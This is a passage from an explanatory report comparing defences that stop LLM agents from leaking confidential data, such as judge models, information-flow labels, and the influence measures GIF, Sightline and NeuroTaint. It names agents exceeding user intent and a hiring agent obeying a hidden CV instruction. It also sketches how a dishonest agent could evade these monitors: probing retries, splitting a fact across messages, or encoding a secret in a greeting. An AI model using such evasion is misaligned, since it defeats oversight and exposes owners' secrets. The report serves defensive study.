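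One remedy is to ask the user for permission less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that letting its coding agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. A sandbox helps less with an assistant that answers email, because nearly everything it sends has to leave the sandbox.

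### A separate model as judge

In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its performance didn't change with session length. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check is a second model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether each risky call may run. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the second model to approve a call. It also removes the results of tool calls because they can contain hidden instructions.

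In the tests Anthropic describes there, the judge blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but mistook something the user said for consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) mentions a similar benchmark result, in which automated reviewers missed some oversteps when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

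Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the judge. After Anthropic gave the judge more information about the computer systems it was protecting, its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

This judge would not have been much use in Leeds. It would have seen the manager's request and three polite sentences to a supplier, but not the memo, which reached the assistant as a tool result. Withholding tool results protects the judge from hidden instructions, but here it would also have withheld the secret.

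### FLOWSEAL

Shim and colleagues' defence, FLOWSEAL, uses labels to choose what the judge sees. Before the agent starts work, the data's owner or an automatic process registers each sensitive record with its text, its owner and the people who may receive it. Much of this information already exists in email headers and document permissions. The labels therefore come from ownership, and the agent doesn't have to work out what is sensitive.

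Ordinary code then sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent reads something, the code checks the result for registered records and logs any it finds. When the agent tries to write or share something, the code looks up the recipient. It allows messages to trusted recipients and stops messages to blocked ones. For anyone else, it collects the records the recipient is not allowed to receive and sends them, with the proposed message, to a separate model.

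That model judges the release without access to the agent's conversation, so an outsider's cover story can reach it only through the message itself. Its instructions are to answer "safe" only if nothing in the message derives from the protected records, including by paraphrase, confirmation or denial. It gives no reasons, since they might reveal what the records contain. If it answers "blocked", the agent can rewrite the message or ask the owner for consent. FLOWSEAL also tells the agent about these rules, but the check runs whether or not the agent follows them.

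In the Leeds case, the judge would have both the memo and the reply. If the judge draws the same inference as the contractor, it should block the reply. It should also allow "Thanks, I'll come back to you next week", which a check based only on lists of readers would stop.

Shim and colleagues compared FLOWSEAL with defences that rely on instructions to the agent. One was a strict procedure for checking identity and obtaining consent, which had worked well against older attacks. In the new attacks, attackers used social engineering to disguise disclosure as shared work, infer facts from what the agent left unchanged, or split a request between two channels.

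| Defence | Protected items leaked under the new attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Items shared when the owner would consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple consent instructions | 13.3–54.7% | 75.9% | 63.2% |
| Strict consent procedure | 43.8–75.6% | 44.7% | 66.6% |
| FLOWSEAL | 0.5–2.3% | 72.4% | 32.7% |

FLOWSEAL leaked between 0% and 3.3% of items across all eight sets of attacks, including older ones from other benchmarks. Of the other methods, simple instructions did best on harmless tasks, but they leaked far more than FLOWSEAL. FLOWSEAL was both safer and more useful than the strict procedure.

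However, the harmless tasks did not need any protected information. In a further test, the request was legitimate and the owner would agree if asked, so sharing was the right outcome. FLOWSEAL shared only 32.7% of the items, about half as many as were shared under either set of instructions. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often, an average of 0.71 times per run compared with about once for the others. That gap looks too small to explain the whole difference. FLOWSEAL is good at withholding data but often fails to release it when it should, which is a serious drawback in an assistant whose job includes sharing information.

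The researchers also replaced the judge with a fixed answer. When the answer was always "blocked", the agent completed none of the harmless tasks, because every recipient was unknown to the system and the owners in this test ignored requests for consent. This is the most extreme form of label creep. When the answer was always "safe", the agent completed 79.4% of the tasks but leaked 24.9% of the protected items under the shared-work attack, compared with 0.5% for the full system. The labels determine when the judge has to decide and what it sees, but most of the system's usefulness and much of its protection depend on the judge's answers.

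Shim and colleagues prove that no protected content can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the judge wrongly answers "safe", but the proof covers only registered records. In one failed test, the agent released a health detail that nobody had registered, so the judge had nothing to compare it with. The judge's most common mistake was missing a paraphrase, and it sometimes blocked messages that mentioned a record without revealing anything. In a small trial on real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage was 34.7% under a defence that only advised the agent and zero under Shim and colleagues' system. But the trial counted only word-for-word disclosures, so it would have missed any leaked paraphrases.

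The design assumes that the agent never leaks on purpose and that the tools work properly. It doesn't cover hidden instructions or side channels such as traffic patterns. A dishonest agent could choose among the wordings that the judge accepts, or spread one fact over several messages that each look harmless. In the tests, FLOWSEAL needed about ten more model calls per run than an undefended agent (57.1 against 46.7), because the agent kept rewriting blocked messages. A dishonest agent could use those retries to learn what gets through.

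### Recovering from a blocked action

What the agent does after a block greatly affects how much work it completes. In Girrens and Wang's system, a rejected plan ends the request, and the model receives no explanation. This keeps an attacker's plan from being adjusted until it passes, but it also keeps an honest agent from correcting itself.

Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA to tell the agent how a block could be cleared. They prove that more reading never helps when the recipient lacks permission, since reading can only make the label stricter. Depending on the problem, the software might offer these remedies:

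- An authorised person or program can approve the call.
- A trusted program can remove the secret parts of the data.
- The agent can complete a missing step, such as obtaining a required sign-off.
- The agent can do the reading in a separate branch.

An approval covers one exact call. If the manager approves an email to the supplier, the assistant can send that text to that recipient. The running label doesn't change, and the next email needs its own approval. This prevents one careless approval from allowing the assistant to send out anything else in the conversation.

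A branch is a temporary copy of the conversation. Suppose the assistant is booking a room for the staff meeting and needs the date, which is in the closure memo. It opens a branch, reads the memo there and returns only the date. The main conversation never contains the rest of the memo. If the assistant abandons the branch, the main conversation's label doesn't change. The date is still restricted unless the company has decided in advance that such dates may go to the people who book rooms.

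APPA checks both the current label and the label that a call would produce. If a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step, checking only the current label would allow the email, because nothing secret has entered the conversation yet.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on an existing set of attacks and on 20 office scenarios of their own. With APPA, the models completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and test, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 attempts. On the office scenarios, one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, completed 88% of tasks with the full system. This fell to 56.5% without branches and to 35.0% without the suggested remedies, though still no attacks succeeded. So most of the agent's usefulness in these scenarios came from being able to recover.

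The office results may overstate APPA's performance. The paper's corresponding author works at Archestra, a software vendor, and the scenarios were designed to test the kinds of recovery that APPA offers. APPA beat two versions of FIDES by a wide margin in those scenarios, but the policies in those versions did not express several of the rules being tested. On the existing benchmark, with ordinary prompts, APPA completed 71 of 150 tasks involving stored memories across the three models, while one of the FIDES versions completed all 150. However, that version did not check the route from memory to the user, and it let through 103 of 150 attacks when the prompts encouraged the model to follow embedded instructions.

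### Planning to avoid needless labels

An agent can avoid some blocks by not reading data it doesn't need. Prudentia, the version of FIDES that shows the model its policies, does this by making the model justify opening any hidden data. Kolluri and colleagues also tested it on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent posts comments or upvotes posts on copies of GitLab and Reddit while attackers plant instructions on the pages. An ordinary agent that asked before every consequential click needed an average of 1.0 to 3.65 approvals per task, depending on the model and site. Prudentia needed no approvals, and no attack succeeded.

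These tasks are easy for this approach because an agent can upvote a post without reading strangers' comments on it, whereas it has to read the Leeds supplier's message to answer it. Prudentia still needed approvals for office tasks that depend on untrusted content, but up to 2.5 times fewer than FIDES, partly because the user could vouch for a whole document at once.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person always stops a harmful action, which seems doubtful given the evidence on approval fatigue. But that evidence is also a better argument for planning than the number of prompts saved. If people check less carefully after fifty prompts, an agent that asks only five times may get more careful answers.

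Planning can't help when the agent needs the memo for one job and then writes an unrelated email in the same conversation. The software could lift the memo's restrictions on that email by measuring which inputs influenced it and dropping the labels of the rest. Some releases would still need a decision. *GIF* (2026) estimates these influences inside the model and then has a language model use the estimates to make the final decision, because the user may have asked for the private information that reaches the output.

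## Measuring how much of an input reaches the output

The software blocked the manager's email to the printer firm because of the closure memo, following the rule that every input taints every output. Costa and colleagues describe this rule as sound but possibly too conservative, and say their framework could accommodate a looser one. Several research groups have tried to replace the rule by measuring which inputs the model actually used. If the measurement misses one of those inputs, secret information from it could reach the output without its label.

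### Leaving documents out

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, tested whether a model needed its restricted documents by taking them away. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes an answer from everything it has retrieved.
2. The software picks a looser label and removes every document with a stricter one.
3. It measures how well the model would have predicted the same answer from the documents that remain.
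4. If the prediction is nearly as good, the model writes a new answer from those documents alone. The software releases the new answer, with the looser label, and discards the first.

The measure in step 3 is perplexity (PPL), which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model was choosing among at each point. A predictable text has a low perplexity. If y is the first answer, C is the full set of documents and C′ is the reduced set, the looser label is acceptable when

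$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid C') - \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid C) \le \lambda$$

where λ is a tolerance that the developer chooses.

The email to the printer firm should pass this test, because it is just as predictable without the memo. The reply to the supplier should fail, because a model without access to the memo would assign a low probability to "We won't need a quote for Leeds next year". The reply would therefore keep the memo's label, and the software would block it.

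Suppose the software wrongly classifies the memo as irrelevant. The secret is still fairly safe, because the assistant now has to write a new reply without the memo, and it would presumably ask for all three quotes. A bad measurement can make the answer worse, but it can't put the memo's contents into an email labelled as public. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that this holds even if hidden instructions mislead the measurement. A small leak remains because the removed documents still influence which label the software picks. With only two labels, this implicit flow can reveal at most one bit per answer.

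The experiments used Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. In one test, each question came with 14 separately labeled documents, which gave 16,384 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right combination 86% of the time. In another test, each of 20 short agent conversations included an untrusted document that was not needed for the answer. The method relaxed the label in 17 conversations with a small model and 19 with a large one. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 9 with the small model and 16 with the large one.

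News articles were harder. The small model relaxed the label in 57% of the cases where this was possible. When it did relax a label, 23% of the time it had dropped an article that the answer needed. Dropping a needed article may have made the rewritten answer worse, but the answer's label was still correct.

The method's main drawback is that it needs extra calls to the model. It needs very few with two labels, but the number can grow exponentially when documents have many labels that don't rank in a single order, which is often the case with lists of permitted readers. An outsider can also make the method useless, though not unsafe, by adding distracting text that keeps the software from ever relaxing the label.

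### Hiding what looks irrelevant

Before the model writes anything, the software in *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the conversation into regions, and a screener picks the ones that seem relevant to the next step. The software joins the labels of those regions and hides every region whose label the joined label does not cover. The model then chooses its next tool call using the regions that remain visible. If the joined label breaks the tool's policy, the software asks the user.

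One version of the screener is a separate language model. The other uses attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words as it produces each new one. The agent first drafts its next message, and a small open model processes the conversation and the draft. A classifier then uses the small model's attention weights to decide which regions mattered. The classifier was right 81% of the time on test data. As with the previous method, a wrong choice lowers quality or leads the agent to ask the user an unnecessary question, because the agent cannot use what the software has hidden.

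On AgentDojo, the office-work benchmark, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. One other attack got through because the text containing it had a trusted label. When there was no attack, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. The attention figure may slightly understate the loss, because the researchers trained that classifier on 40 of AgentDojo's own test cases. The loss was larger on the Slack tasks, where the agent completed only 22% with one screener and 33% with the other. Many of those tasks involve acting on the contents of an untrusted website, so the labels correctly restricted the agent. Either screener roughly doubled the cost of running the agent.

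Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 test cases about private data in shopping, payments and flight booking. An agent that always asked for confirmation did so needlessly in 11 cases. The language-model screener asked needlessly in 3 and the attention screener in 6. Each screener failed to ask in 4 cases where it should have. The test is small, but it suggests that screening can remove many of the confirmation prompts that tire people out.

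### Measuring the flow in bits

Both of these methods produce a yes or no for each input. *GIF*, a June 2026 paper from researchers at Columbia University, introduces Geometric Information Flow, which instead measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in a passage of the input.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. It uses the embeddings to compute a probability for every possible next token. GIF adds a little random noise to the embeddings of one passage only. If the next-token probabilities barely change, the passage has little influence at that point, but if they change a lot, someone who sees the output could learn something about the passage.

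Let U be the random nudge, drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ in every direction, and let Y be the next token. The ideal measure is the mutual information I(U;Y), the number of bits that the token reveals about the nudge. Computing it exactly would mean averaging the model's behaviour over every possible nudge, which is impractical for a large model. GIF therefore replaces the model with a much simpler system that behaves in nearly the same way for small nudges:

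$$Z = AU + N$$

Here Z is the output of the simpler system, N is random noise with variance 1, and the matrix A describes how strongly each direction of nudge moves the next-token probabilities. Engineers call this a Gaussian channel, and there is an exact formula for the information it carries:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det(I + \tau AA^{\top})$$

The I inside this formula is the identity matrix. If there is only one direction, A is a single number a, and the formula becomes

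$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \tau a^2)$$

The nudge adds variance τa² to the output and the noise adds variance 1, so τa² is the signal-to-noise ratio. If τa² is 3, the flow is ½ log₂(1 + 3), which is 1 bit. A ratio of 15 gives 2 bits. If a is zero, the output doesn't depend on the passage and the flow is zero. The bits from independent directions add up.

The matrix A combines three things that software can compute from the model:

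$$A = F^{1/2}WJ, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$$

J describes how the model's internal state responds to the nudge, and W converts that state into a score for each possible token. F converts changes in the scores into changes in p, the list of next-token probabilities. It depends only on p, and it later becomes the method's weak point.

*GIF* illustrates the measure with an agent that screens job applicants. The employer instructs it to recommend only people with at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript, but has hidden a line in the CV telling the agent to recommend them anyway at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow into the recommendation to the hidden line, about three times the 27 bits it attributes to the hiring criteria. It attributes another 16 bits to the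 rest of the text.

These figures are useful for comparing passages. They don't mean that 82 bits of the CV appear in the recommendation, and a larger τ would raise all three. A high figure doesn't prove wrongdoing, since an honest CV ought to influence a hiring decision. Determining whether the influence was legitimate requires a separate check.

The exact calculation is also too slow for everyday use, because it needs thousands of passes through the model for each output token. Instead, GIF estimates a simpler upper bound from a few random probes. With the fewest probes, the estimate ranked input tokens in almost the same order as the exact calculation (a rank correlation of 0.957), but the amounts were often quite inaccurate. In practice, GIF is mostly useful for ranking parts of the input by how much they mattered.

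### What "locally sound" means

A measure of leakage is sound if it never understates the true flow. *GIF* proves a weaker property, local soundness:

$$I(U;Y) \le \mathrm{GIF}(\tau) + o(\tau) \quad \text{as } \tau \to 0$$

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ, so for small enough nudges, any undercount of the information by the formula is negligible. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, so there is little reason to doubt it. They note that this check doesn't certify any deployed model.

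But the possible values of a secret rarely differ by small amounts. An outsider wants to know whether the memo says that Leeds will close or stay open. Swapping one for the other is a large change, which the theorem doesn't cover. The output might hardly respond to tiny changes around "close" and yet be completely different if the memo said "keep open".

A score of zero doesn't guarantee that an input had no effect on the output. In one of the paper's examples, an agent turns a user's private notes into a public Reddit comment that names a neighbour but leaves out the neighbour's address. GIF gives the address a flow of zero, while an attention measure gives it 9%. The paper treats the zero as a certificate that nothing flowed, but the theorem can't rule out that a different address would have changed the comment.

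The guarantee also concerns one next token, given everything before it. An agent's disclosure may build up over many tokens and several tool calls.

### GIF in practice

The researchers tested GIF on three agent benchmarks with six open models. For each run, they counted how many of the highest-scoring input tokens belonged to text that the benchmark had marked as an attack or as private. The table shows how well this count separated runs with a violation from harmless ones, using the top 50 tokens and averaging over the six models. Each value is the chance that a run with a violation scores higher than a harmless run, which would be 0.50 for guessing.

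| Benchmark | Type of violation | GIF | Attention method from RTBAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Hidden instructions obeyed | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB | Hidden instructions obeyed | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | Private data disclosed | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The paper's abstract claims "near-perfect recall", meaning that GIF finds almost every violation. The results above measure something different, and they are far from perfect for private data, which matters most for the Leeds memo. With only the top five tokens, the figure for AgentDAM falls to 0.64. The test also favored GIF because the benchmark already identified the private tokens.

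GIF looks more useful for selecting what a judge reads. In a second test, GIF showed a language model only the one to three passages with the most influence on a tool call, and the model decided whether to allow the call. Its verdicts were between 0.97 and 1.22 times as accurate, across several measures, as when the same model read the full record of the run. With one passage, it needed 27% to 37% as many tokens on the two benchmarks with hidden instructions, and 76% to 81% as many on AgentDAM, because those records were already short. Small models benefited most. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo and MSB at less than an eightieth of the price.

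The measurement requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for closed models such as GPT-5.5. GIF avoids this problem by running the same text through a small open model. The researchers analysed AgentDojo runs by GPT-OSS 120B using a model from a different family that was 200 times smaller, and the judge's overall accuracy score changed by at most 0.7 percentage points.

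### When the model is sure of itself

In November 2026, *Sightline* raised a serious objection to GIF and other methods that rely on small changes. These methods give a weaker signal when the model is confident, and a model is often most confident when a single input has determined its output.

Suppose the assistant is choosing between two ways to continue its reply, leaving Leeds out or putting it in. Let z be the lead that the first option has over the second in the model's scoring. The probability of the first option is

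$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and the rate at which its logarithm changes as z changes is

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1 - p$$

If the model is undecided (p = 0.5), this rate is 0.5. If the memo has made the model 99% sure, the rate is 0.01, so the signal is fifty times weaker even though the memo now matters far more. The matrix F in GIF's formula has the same problem, because with two options its effect is proportional to p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 to about 0.01.

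The paper constructs an extreme case in which one input alone decides between two tokens. The measured sensitivity is only about 0.00000004, even though reversing the input reverses the output. High confidence is also common in real use. In a fifth of the outputs collected from Qwen3-8B, the model assigned less than 1% of the probability to all other tokens combined.

Removing an input and checking what changes has a different weakness. If the closure date appears in both the memo and the minutes of a meeting, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Siddiqui and colleagues largely avoid this by removing every document above a given label at once, so any remaining copy is in a document that label allows.

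### Attention as evidence

*Sightline* examines attention, as one of the RTBAS screeners does, but gives a better reason for doing so. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, only attention moves information from one position in the text to another. *Sightline* proves that if no later position attends to a passage, small changes to that passage cannot affect the output. Attention weights also don't contain the factor 1 − p, so they need not shrink when the model is confident.

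Attention is still imperfect evidence. Models attend to many things they don't use, such as the punctuation that separates two parts of a prompt. A passage can also, provably, decide the output while receiving almost no attention, though no such case was found in practice. Each of the 11,746 real flows in the Qwen3-8B data received at least 1% of the attention from 11 or more of the model's 1,152 attention heads, the units that each assign their own weights.

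Sightline is trained on labeled examples to distinguish inputs the model used from inputs it only attended to. It runs the model once over a recorded prompt and output, then computes three numbers for each attention head and each input: the average attention, the peak attention, and the input's share of the attention to the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 3,456 numbers per input. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines them into one score. The training labels came from a majority vote of three large language models, which read each prompt and output and judged whether the output reflected the input.

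The researchers tested this on prompts from ordinary open-source programs. These programs usually have a template with gaps for content such as a user's question or a document, and each gap counts as an input. On the outputs where the model was most confident, Sightline ranked a real flow above a false one between 90.9% and 96.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% to 75.3% for GIF. When the researchers inserted two extra copies of the same content, Sightline scored at least 99%, while the score for removing one copy at a time fell to between 54.0% and 68.8%.

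It is also quick, analysing one call in 0.12 to 0.20 seconds, while GIF takes 7 to 14 times as long. Collecting the attention figures while the model writes adds about 2% to the writing time.

### Choosing how many flows to miss

The software drops an input's label if the input's score falls below a threshold. *Sightline* sets this threshold with conformal prediction, a method that limits how often real flows fall below it.

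Suppose a developer has labelled examples from 999 projects and is willing to miss 1% of real flows. The developer picks one real flow at random from each project, sorts the 999 scores, and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest. If a real flow from a new project resembles the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000. This holds for any score, but a bad score makes the threshold so low that the software can drop hardly any labels.

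The main test covered 2,103 families of software projects (each a project and its copies) that Sightline had not seen in training. The researchers set the threshold on about half of the families and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. Every method missed about 1% of the real flows, as the theory predicts. The table shows the percentage of spurious flows, or labels from inputs that the output did not use, that each method removed.

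| Method | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 65.6 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 43.9 |
| Attention method from RTBAS | 29.4 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 26.8 |
| GIF | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 12.1 |

GIF does so badly because many real flows into confident outputs score near zero, and a threshold low enough to catch them also flags most spurious flows. The comparison is a little unfair, since GIF's designers meant it to pick out evidence for a judge. The Sightline team also implemented all the rival methods itself, though it included a variant of GIF that did better than the original on most of the team's tests.

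In these programs, removing half of the spurious inputs changes the labels on only perhaps six or seven inputs in every hundred, because just 12% to 14% were spurious in the first place. Programmers seldom put things in a prompt that the model won't need. An agent's conversation probably contains far more irrelevant material, like the memo in the printer email, so the method may matter more there. In the AgentDojo test, Sightline removed half of the needless labels and kept enough of the right ones for an integrity policy to block all 34 tool calls that would have carried out an attack.

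### The limits of a 1% guarantee

A 1% miss rate is an average, and the rate may be higher for some kinds of output. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-8B, the researchers set the threshold to miss 5% of real flows overall. Among the most confident fifth of outputs, Sightline missed 10.1% of real flows and GIF missed 27.4%. A developer can reduce this gap by setting a separate threshold for each level of confidence, though the system will then remove somewhat fewer labels. Even at a 1% miss rate, an assistant that handles 200 real flows a day will lose about two labels a day, and anything it later writes from those outputs will lack the labels too.

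The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so that shuffling the two groups together would make no statistical difference (exchangeability). The guarantee held up reasonably well under ordinary change. When the researchers set the threshold on one collection of projects and tested it on another, Sightline still missed about 1% of real flows and removed between 43.8% and 60.1% of the spurious ones. However, none of this was live company data, because a language model had filled gaps in the prompts with made-up but plausible values.

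An attacker's attempts won't necessarily resemble the calibration data. An attacker who wants to get a secret out will look for the kind of flow that scores low, and the 1% doesn't measure how often they will succeed. If a certain way of using the memo always scores below the threshold, an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

A model hiding a flow on purpose would be even harder to catch, partly because Sightline's training labels come from language models that read the prompt and the output and look for a visible connection. Suppose the assistant signals the closure by choosing one of two ordinary greetings. The labelling models would see no connection between the greeting and the memo, so they would probably mark the memo as unused. With enough such examples in its training data, Sightline would learn to do the same.

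Using a small open model to analyse a larger one makes this worse. The small model can estimate which inputs would lead an ordinary model to write a given text. Its estimates can't account for a private code that exists only in the larger model, so they give no basis for connecting the greeting with the memo. Good agreement between small and large models on honest text is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on dishonest text.

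None of the four papers tested a model that was trying to hide a flow. Their attacks came from outsiders who planted instructions or misleading data, and their privacy tests mostly covered accidental leaks. The reported miss rates therefore apply to models that use their inputs in ordinary ways.

The methods that hide inputs before the model writes depend much less on the model's honesty, because an assistant that doesn't receive the memo cannot encode it in a greeting. GIF and Sightline only drop labels from text the model has already written with the memo in view, so when they miss a flow, the secret is already in the email. A company could combine the two approaches by having the assistant write the printer email again without the memo when Sightline predicts that the memo is irrelevant. This would roughly double the computation needed to write each such message, but a wrong prediction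 would spoil an email to the printer firm instead of disclosing the closure.

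## Provenance records: reconstructing where an output came from

Suppose the Leeds reply went out three weeks ago, the contractor has told the staff, and the board wants to know how he found out. Measuring which inputs influenced that email would help, but someone also has to reconstruct what the assistant read, saved and sent over several conversations. That is possible only if software recorded those actions at the time. Provenance is a record of which data, steps and actors produced an item. Companies also use the word for watermarks and tags that mark content as made by AI, but those don't show which data went into it.

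### Where, why and how

Databases and scientific computing have used provenance for years, mostly to find errors and establish who was responsible for a result. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes the usual standard, the World Wide Web Consortium's PROV. It records entities (pieces of data), activities (the steps that use or produce them) and agents (the people or systems responsible for a step). In the Leeds case, the memo and the reply are entities, opening the memo and sending the reply are activities, and the manager and her assistant are agents.

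Database researchers distinguish three kinds of provenance for a result. Where-provenance is the place a value came from. Why-provenance is the set of source records needed to justify the result. How-provenance describes how the steps combined and changed those records.

The answers can be very different for the same sentence. In "We won't need a quote for Leeds next year", the name "Leeds" probably came from the supplier's own message, so the supplier already knows it. The sentence is there because of the memo. Without the memo, the assistant would have asked for three quotes. The assistant made the sentence by dropping the plant that is closing from the list and wording the result politely. An investigator who traced only where the words came from would clear the email.

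In a database, the "why" question has an exact answer because the query is written down and anyone can rerun it with a record removed. A language model has no written query to inspect, so the tools described here can only estimate the answer or give a conservative one.

### A record compared with a label

Software can use a label such as "manager only" to decide instantly whether an email can be sent, but the label doesn't show which document caused the restriction or what the assistant did with it. A provenance record shows the whole path the information took, but it doesn't block anything unless other software or a person acts on it.

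The extra detail matters most when a label was wrong. Suppose someone marked the closure memo as public by mistake and noticed on Friday. Every label computed from it during the week is wrong too, and correcting the memo's label doesn't recall emails that were already sent. With a provenance record, the company can list everything the assistant wrote after opening the memo and work out whom to contact. Data lineage products offer something similar for files, but they tend to lose track of the sources when a model writes new text.

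### How NeuroTaint traces an action

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to find flows in an agent's log after a run. Its default sources suit detecting attacks by outsiders, but a company can add others in a settings file. For the Leeds case, the company would add the tool that searches the manager's files.

NeuroTaint starts by building a graph in which each node is a tool call, recorded with its arguments and session, and links show where data from a source could have travelled. When the assistant saves a note, the software saves the note's sources with it and restores them if a later session retrieves the note. For the Leeds reply, links would run from both the memo and the supplier's message to the outgoing email. The graph alone doesn't show that either one affected the email's wording.

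When the log reaches a sink, the software searches the outgoing text for content from each linked source. It makes four comparisons, starting with the cheapest:

- It looks for a random marker that it attached to the source's text when the agent read it.
- It measures overlapping wording, and raises an alarm if the match covers at least 15% of the shorter text.
- It compares meanings using embeddings, and raises an alarm at a similarity of 0.60 or more.
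- It splits the source into chunks of a few sentences and compares each one, so that a single relevant paragraph doesn't disappear in a long page.

The Leeds reply would probably get past all of these if the memo were the only source. It would evade the first two just as it evades the markers and fingerprints in data loss prevention, and it is mostly about quotes, so even the paragraph announcing the closure might not be similar enough. (The overlap formula, read literally, allows gaps between matching words. Almost any long memo would then match a 21-word email, so the working version presumably looks for unbroken stretches.)

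If the search finds nothing, NeuroTaint tests whether the source affected the decision. It copies the conversation, replacing the source in the copy with a bland placeholder such as "No relevant information found". A language model reads both versions and judges whether the agent would still have made the same call with the same arguments. If not, NeuroTaint reports an influence. Without the memo, the assistant would have no reason to leave out Leeds, so a competent model should judge that the assistant would not have sent this reply. The email asking the printer firm for an engineer should pass, because the assistant would have sent it anyway, whereas a cautious label would block both messages.

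NeuroTaint defines influence by what would happen in an actual second run, but it doesn't rerun the agent. Another model predicts the result, and the confidence score is that model's own estimate. NeuroTaint also neutralises one source at a time, so like other removal tests it can miss a fact that appears in two documents.

The order of the steps creates another problem for the Leeds case. NeuroTaint runs the removal test only when the text search has found nothing, and the paper's sample settings list email reading as a source. Because a reply usually resembles the message it answers, the search could match the Leeds reply to the supplier's request. NeuroTaint would then report a real but harmless flow from the supplier's message back to the supplier and, going by the published description, would never test the memo. Running the removal test separately for every source would fix this but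 would require more calls to the judge.

### TaintBench

No existing benchmark labelled flows of this kind, so Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 open-source agent frameworks. In half of them, content from a source is meant to reach or influence a sink. The rest contain no such flow, though a source and a sink may both appear. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Cai and colleagues ran each scenario five times and took the majority verdict.

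The headline measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real flows found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

NeuroTaint scored 0.928, from a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935. The version of FIDES in the comparison scored 0.522.

The FIDES baseline's F1 score is suspiciously low. A program that raised an alarm on every scenario would find all 200 flows, and half of its alarms would be correct, which gives an F1 of 0.667. A strict labelling system should behave rather like that program, since every later tool call inherits the untrusted label. Yet the FIDES baseline missed 92 of the 200 flows.

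This may be because the baseline raised no alarms on four of the frameworks (Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern), where it missed 40 flows. It scored 0.889 on LangGraph. Since the frameworks' scenarios come from a common set of templates, such large differences probably have more to do with how the researchers connected FIDES to each framework's tools than with labelling itself. Without those four frameworks, the baseline's score would rise to about 0.58, still below that of the program that flags everything.

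The two systems also have different purposes. FIDES decides whether an action may run, and it deliberately blocks some harmless actions because it can't rule out a flow. TaintBench counts each of those blocks as an error, so it measures label creep as misclassification. In 140 scenarios where a source and a sink appeared with no flow between them, the FIDES baseline raised an alarm 94 times and NeuroTaint once. On two older benchmarks, which score unsafe actions instead of flows, the two systems performed almost identically, scoring 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent and 0.760 each on a subset of ToolEmu.

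NeuroTaint's own false alarms deserve a closer look as well.

| Scenarios without a flow | Number | False alarms, NeuroTaint | False alarms, FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and sink appear, no flow | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Clean scenarios shared across frameworks | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Output on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Output the model could write from general knowledge | 6 | 1 | 3 |

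NeuroTaint was wrong in all 14 cases where the output merely shared a topic with the source. The order of its steps may again be the cause, because once the text search finds a resemblance, NeuroTaint doesn't run a removal test that could correct the result. In a company, an assistant's emails and the files it reads are nearly always about the same plants, customers and suppliers. These 14 scenarios are only 7% of the harmless ones in TaintBench, so the overall precision is probably higher than NeuroTaint would achieve in office work.

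The threshold settings make the low false-alarm rate harder to interpret. The paper gives 0.60 as the ordinary threshold for similarity of meaning, but says that "safe-control policies" used 0.95. If that means the harmless scenarios ran with the stricter threshold, the detector needed a closer match to raise an alarm in the cases where any alarm would have been false. A company can't set its threshold this way because it doesn't know in advance which emails are harmless.

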